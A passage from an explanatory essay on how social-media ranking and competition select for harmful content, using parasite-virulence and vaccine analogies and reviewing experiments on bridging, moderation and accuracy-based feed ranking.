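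Banchio and colleagues conclude that making it easier to leave a dominant platform can't help users until enough of them pay attention to harm. Warning labels could raise that number and lead both platforms to show less harmful content, though the dominant one might then attract everybody. Their policy paper, *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2026), cites evidence that up to 60% of social-media users have problems with self-control. This is reason to doubt that competition alone will protect them, but it doesn't show how many users must pay attention to harm in practice before competition helps.

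Field evidence gives some support to the pessimistic models. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts reduced the time users spent and the advertisements they saw, so a platform that sells advertising can lose money by removing such posts. The Chicago students' switch to other social apps fits Ichihashi and Kim's case of scarce time, in which platforms draw users' time from one another. But people who quit a platform on their own moved much less of their time to other social apps, so users' total time on social media isn't fixed.

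These experiments don't show how companies respond to one another, because each changed what a few users did while the platforms stayed the same. A better test would track content on existing platforms when a large competitor enters or leaves a country, as when India banned TikTok in 2020. If competition for users' time makes feeds more harmful, feeds on the remaining platforms should have become less harmful in India than in similar countries that kept TikTok, at least until new short-video apps replaced it.

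## Can smaller communities, moderation or other ranking goals reverse the selection?

A platform's feed may still reward the posts that draw the most reactions, whichever platform wins users' time. A company or regulator can try to change this by keeping posts within small groups, acting against harmful posts, or ranking for something other than engagement. Research on how parasites respond to isolation and vaccines gives some idea of what might happen.

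### Posts that can't travel far

In most models, parasites evolve to be milder when they can reach only nearby hosts, as Cressler and colleagues explain. A damaging strain that spreads fast soon infects all the hosts around it and then can't spread further, which biologists call self-shading.

Suppose an aggressive strain of a disease infects three hosts a day but kills its host in two days, while a mild strain infects one host every two days and lasts ten days. If hosts mix freely, the aggressive strain can cause six new infections and the mild one five, so the aggressive strain spreads more. Now suppose each host meets only its four neighbours, one of which infected it, and a new uninfected neighbour arrives every five days. The aggressive strain runs out of neighbours after infecting about three, while the mild one lasts long enough to infect the newcomers too and can still reach five.

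Isolation favours mild strains in two other ways. A damaging strain may kill its whole cluster of hosts before it reaches another cluster. A parasite's closest competitors are also often its relatives, so a strain that spreads slowly leaves more hosts for them.

The experimental support is good. In several experiments with viruses that infect bacteria, milder strains did better when researchers restricted the viruses' movement. This more or less imposed self-shading, since only viruses at the edge of an infected cluster could reach new hosts. Boots and Mealor instead restricted the movement of the hosts. They used a virus that spreads when hosts eat infected corpses, and it evolved to infect fewer hosts.

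A feed that draws only on friends or groups somewhat resembles a population of isolated clusters. Someone who posts insults in a group of 50 may soon run out of people who will put up with them, while a feed that draws on the whole platform can keep showing the insults to new strangers. This is only a hypothesis, and it may not hold for groups that like hostility. In the models an infected host is no longer available, but a user can enjoy insults every day, so such a group may never tire of them. Groups also aren't fully isolated, because people join several and reshare posts from one to another. Facebook's 2018 formula encouraged such resharing, though it was meant to favour friends and family.

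*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* explores the question with simulations of 10,000 users. The table gives the average quality (informativeness) of the posts users saw, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Simulated platform | Where posts come from | Newest first | Most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Groups | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Facebook | Friends, groups and pages | 0.41 | 0.48 |
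| Twitter | Followed accounts | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TikTok | Everyone | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Popularity ranking improved quality slightly on the simulated Facebook and Twitter, because users there reshared only posts that met their own standards. On the simulated TikTok, the first few posts to become popular filled everyone's feed and stayed there. Their quality depended mostly on luck and ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 across ten runs.

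So even the TikTok result doesn't show selection for bad posts. The real TikTok also tailors its feed to each user and drops old posts, which should make it harder for a few early posts to dominate. The Reddit result is weak reassurance, because fewer than 1% of posts on that simulated platform reached anyone, so the ranking had very little to sort. The simulated creators also never learned from their results, so the study can't show whether small groups would lead creators to make less harmful posts.

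Evidence from real platforms is limited. Offensive posts are very rare on Nextdoor, but neighbours may be polite because they meet in the street. Usenet was also divided into separate groups, but its long conversations were as prone to toxicity as those on later platforms. No published experiment seems to have moved whole communities from a platform-wide feed to a local one and then tracked what their members wrote.

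### Vaccines that keep hosts alive

Some vaccines stop a parasite from spreading. Others only stop it from killing the host, and these can favour more damaging strains.

The formula for R₀ shows why. With the square-root curve and μ + γ = 0.10 per day, the optimal virulence was 0.10. Now suppose that every host receives a vaccine that cuts the extra death rate by a fraction e but leaves transmission unchanged. If v is still the death rate that a strain causes in an unvaccinated host, then

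R₀ = bS√v / (μ + γ + (1 − e)v)

and the optimum becomes

v = (μ + γ) / (1 − e)

If e = 0.8, the optimum rises to 0.50. Vaccinated hosts then die of the infection at a rate of 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 per day, the same rate as hosts before anyone had the vaccine. Unvaccinated hosts die at five times that rate.

A vaccine that instead cuts transmission by 80% multiplies R₀ by 0.2 for every strain. The optimum stays at 0.10, but the highest R₀ in the earlier example falls from 3.2 to 0.6, so the disease dies out. If strains compete within hosts, blocking infection can even favour milder strains, because fewer hosts catch a second strain.

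Vaccines that neutralise a toxin can also favour milder strains. If the toxin no longer benefits the parasite but still takes resources to make, selection should reduce its production.

Read, Baigent and colleagues tested the idea with Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens that causes tumours and paralysis, in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (2015). Farmers have vaccinated against it since 1970, but vaccinated birds can still catch the virus and pass it on. The two deadliest strains in the study killed every unvaccinated bird within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds shed less each day but lived for weeks, so in total they shed at least thousands of times more of these strains.

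The team then housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated ones. When the infected birds were unvaccinated, neither of the two deadliest strains spread to any of the healthy birds, but when the infected birds were vaccinated, both strains spread to all the healthy birds, which then died.

This is strong evidence that the vaccine can keep strains in circulation that would otherwise die out with their hosts. It doesn't establish that the vaccine made the virus deadlier in the first place. Read and colleagues point out that farmers also began keeping meat chickens for about half as long, which alone should favour strains that kill faster. In the short run, the vaccine may also protect unvaccinated birds from less extreme strains. *Livestock disease resilience* cites experiments in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from a vaccinated bird, and *Pathogen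 transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* attributes this to the smaller dose they receive.

Marek's disease may also be unusual. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, note that some human vaccines have been in use for many decades without any large rise in virulence, though whooping cough may have become somewhat worse. They distinguish two ways a virus can respond to a vaccine that slows its growth. In a growth response, the virus multiplies faster to compensate, which makes it more dangerous to unvaccinated people. In an escape response, it changes so that the vaccine no longer affects it, and it need not become more harmful. The original theory left out escape, which is partly why it predicted trouble from so many vaccines.

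### Which kind of vaccine does moderation resemble?

Nobody appears to have directly tested the comparison between moderation and vaccines, so it remains a hypothesis. The comparison depends on whether a measure reduces the spread of harmful posts or only the harm they do to each viewer.

Wellbeing tools, such as reminders to take a break, mostly protect the user without changing the ranking. In the earlier illustration, the company's best level of harm was h = x/c, where x is ordinary turnover and c is the extra exit caused by each unit of harm. If a tool halves the harm that users feel from a given feed, it also halves c, so the best level of h doubles. People with the tool then feel as much harm as before, and people without it feel twice as much. This reasoning applies to the company's choices and hardly at all to a single post. A company might also offer such tools because it wants less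 harm, in which case it wouldn't respond by making the feed more harmful.

A company can stop a post's spread by removing it quickly. If removal takes two days and most posts get nearly all their views in the first day, removal does little except favour posts that spread fast. A warning label could also limit spread if it discourages people from clicking and sharing. If they watch and share the post as much as before but no longer believe it, the label protects people who see it, but a copy without the label can still mislead others.

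Companies can aim downranking (lowering a post's score) at harmful posts, so it can do more than a vaccine that cuts transmission equally for every strain. In an earlier example, each view led to 1.2 further views for a mild video and 1.5 for a harsh one. Cutting the harsh video's reach by more than a fifth would make the mild one spread faster. A cut of a quarter, for instance, would lower the harsh video's figure to about 1.1. Facebook takes this approach when it reduces the reach of borderline posts.

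Creators can respond to a filter, though, and Bull and Antia's distinction between escape and growth responses applies here. Misspelling a banned word to get past the filter is an escape, and the post stays about as harmful as before. If a creator instead makes the next post more shocking to win back lost views, that is a growth response, which is worse for anyone the filter doesn't protect.

Some evidence from the pandemic suggests that moderation can make the remaining content worse. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* cites a study of Facebook's attempts to remove vaccine misinformation, in which vaccine-sceptical content became more misleading and more likely to appear in users' feeds. A study of Twitter found that posts by vaccine-sceptical accounts became more viral and less informative after the company took action. It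 looks as if the content evolved in response to moderation, but both studies were observational, and the pandemic was changing what people wrote about vaccines at the same time. The more careful sceptics may also have stopped posting. The explanation given for Facebook is that its mix of groups and pages let determined users get around the rules, which sounds more like users evading moderation than content evolving in response to it. Other studies of moderation have had mixed results.

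### Changing what the feed rewards

Moderation is meant to hold back posts that would otherwise rank highly. A platform could instead change the ranking score so that those posts lose their advantage.

Bridging-based ranking, a well-developed proposal, favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose a post mocking Republicans gets 90 likes from Democrats and 10 from Republicans, while an explanation of a hospital budget gets 40 from each. Ranking by total likes puts the mockery first, by 100 to 80, but ranking by the lower of the two counts puts the explanation first, by 40 to 10. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook and X have both used this approach, though not in their main feeds. X uses it to decide which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts.

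The largest test of such ideas is the one that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran around the 2024 American election. They contacted more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who completed a first survey and kept a browser extension for at least a week. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds that these people saw on their computers. It assigned them at random to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

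- "Bridging" moved posts and comments up if a classifier detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- "Bridging, less toxic" also moved insults, moral outrage and similar content down.
- "Surprising views" replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- "Approval from both sides" replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
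- "Added news" inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The team measured polarization with an index of how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other, and how much more comfortable they were having friends from their own party. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, roughly as much as American polarization has grown every two and a half years, though this change isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

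The table shows the separate effects, with time in minutes per day. User experience combines questions about useful information, meaningful contact with others, and content that people found upsetting or bad for the world. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
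| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Bridging, less toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Surprising views | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Approval from both sides | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five rankings lowered polarization a little, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that a fairly broad range of changes might work. But the team compared every ranking with the same group of people using their usual feeds, so a chance rise in that group's polarization would have made all five look effective. The study also had ten main outcomes, so at least one was more likely to change by chance. Still, the effect on warmth is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

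The experiment gives less support to bridging than its headline result suggests. The ranking closest to bridging, based on approval from both sides, had the smallest effect on polarization and cut time on X by about a sixth. The differences in polarization between rankings could be due to chance, so they don't show that adding news works and ranking by approval from both sides doesn't.

It is also unclear whether users benefited overall. They felt warmer towards the other party, but their reported experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations on average, mainly because of added news and surprising views. There was no detectable effect on their knowledge of the news or their support for political violence.

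Stray and colleagues report that, for all five rankings together, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. The gain on X is about 11% of the time participants spent there on their computers. However, these figures are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two bridging-classifier rankings combined, so they may not describe the other three. The simple average of the five separate estimates for X is a gain of only 0.13 minutes a day. According to the published figure, total time on the three platforms fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance.

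The losses are small enough that a company could probably afford them, and on X some of these rankings may pay for themselves. The experiment couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so both the benefits and the losses could be larger if a platform changed its own rankings.

### Ranking for accuracy

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) compared bridging with a ranking designed to make beliefs more accurate. About 500 Americans first upvoted, downvoted or skipped posts on six topics. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions about the summer of 2023, such as whether July would be the hottest on record. Toxic posts attracted more votes.

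Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs on each topic, saw three posts about it and stated their beliefs again. Some saw posts at random or those with the most votes of either kind. For others, the feed was one of these:

- Personalised engagement ranking showed people the posts that their own political side had most often voted up.
- Bridging showed the posts with the most even balance of votes from liberals and conservatives.
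- "Intelligence-based" ranking showed liberals the posts that conservatives had liked and liberals had passed over, and did the reverse for conservatives. The idea is that these posts may contain inconvenient facts that a person's own side tends to ignore.

People thought well of the posts they saw under personalised engagement ranking, but their beliefs ended up more polarised and less accurate than with any other feed. Bridging brought people's beliefs closer together on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy on some, but neither was best in every case.

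This is one of the few experiments to link engagement ranking to false beliefs, but it tested accuracy with only three predictions. Two of the three events didn't happen, so a feed that made people more doubtful would tend to score well. Burton and colleagues also calculated their results from 10,000 simulated groups of 100 people, drawn from only about 200 real participants per feed, so the groups overlapped heavily. Participants also had to look at the posts they were given, whereas real users could leave.

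### Would platforms use these rankings?

A company has little reason to adopt a ranking that reduces time on its platform. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that nobody yet knows how far bridging and engagement conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest in *Bridging Systems* that a platform could make bridging one part of its score and remain financially viable. The results for X are encouraging on this point, but those for Facebook aren't. Burton and colleagues think regulation may be necessary, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*.

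A company would also have to defend its choice of ranking goal. Someone must decide which divides matter, and favouring posts that please both sides may leave out a minority whose complaint is unpopular with both. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million links shared on Facebook and found that a simple form of bridging could favour more reliable websites but also push down links on controversial topics. A recipe, for example, will nearly always have broader approval than an article on abortion. Comparing articles on abortion only with each other would avoid this. Harvard's Ash Center proposes that the people affected should help choose ranking goals.

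Ranking posts by what users say they want to see would let each user choose, but on Twitter it mostly removed attacks on the user's own side. One of the Bluesky feeds described by Northwestern University limited very frequent posters. This approach avoids judging what people say, but it could also silence someone reporting live on a flood.

Users may not have to wait for the large companies to change their rankings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that some of the team's members are building open-source rankings for Bluesky and related apps. People who choose such a feed probably already dislike hostility, though, and creators will have little reason to write for it until it has a large audience.

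### Would creators game them?

All these rankings rest on the hope that creators would learn from them, as they do from engagement, and write less hostile posts. Stray and colleagues expect this learning to strengthen the effect if a whole platform changes its ranking. Their experiment couldn't test this because it altered only a few thousand feeds, and creators would hardly have noticed their posts doing better there.

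Creators could also learn to score well with the ranking software without becoming less harmful. The team planned to use a classifier for nuance, but dropped it after finding that it mostly measured comment length. If a large platform had ranked by that score, its users would have learned to write longer comments. Language models would make it easy to imitate the qualities that raise a score.

A ranking that uses real votes from both sides is harder to game than a classifier, because a creator has to please opponents or control fake accounts that pass for them. Some gaming would also be tolerable, because readers would see fewer insults even if people feigned courtesy to gain reach.

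But bridging would still select only for what its score measures, so it would do nothing to stop a useless insomnia cure that appeals equally to Democrats and Republicans.
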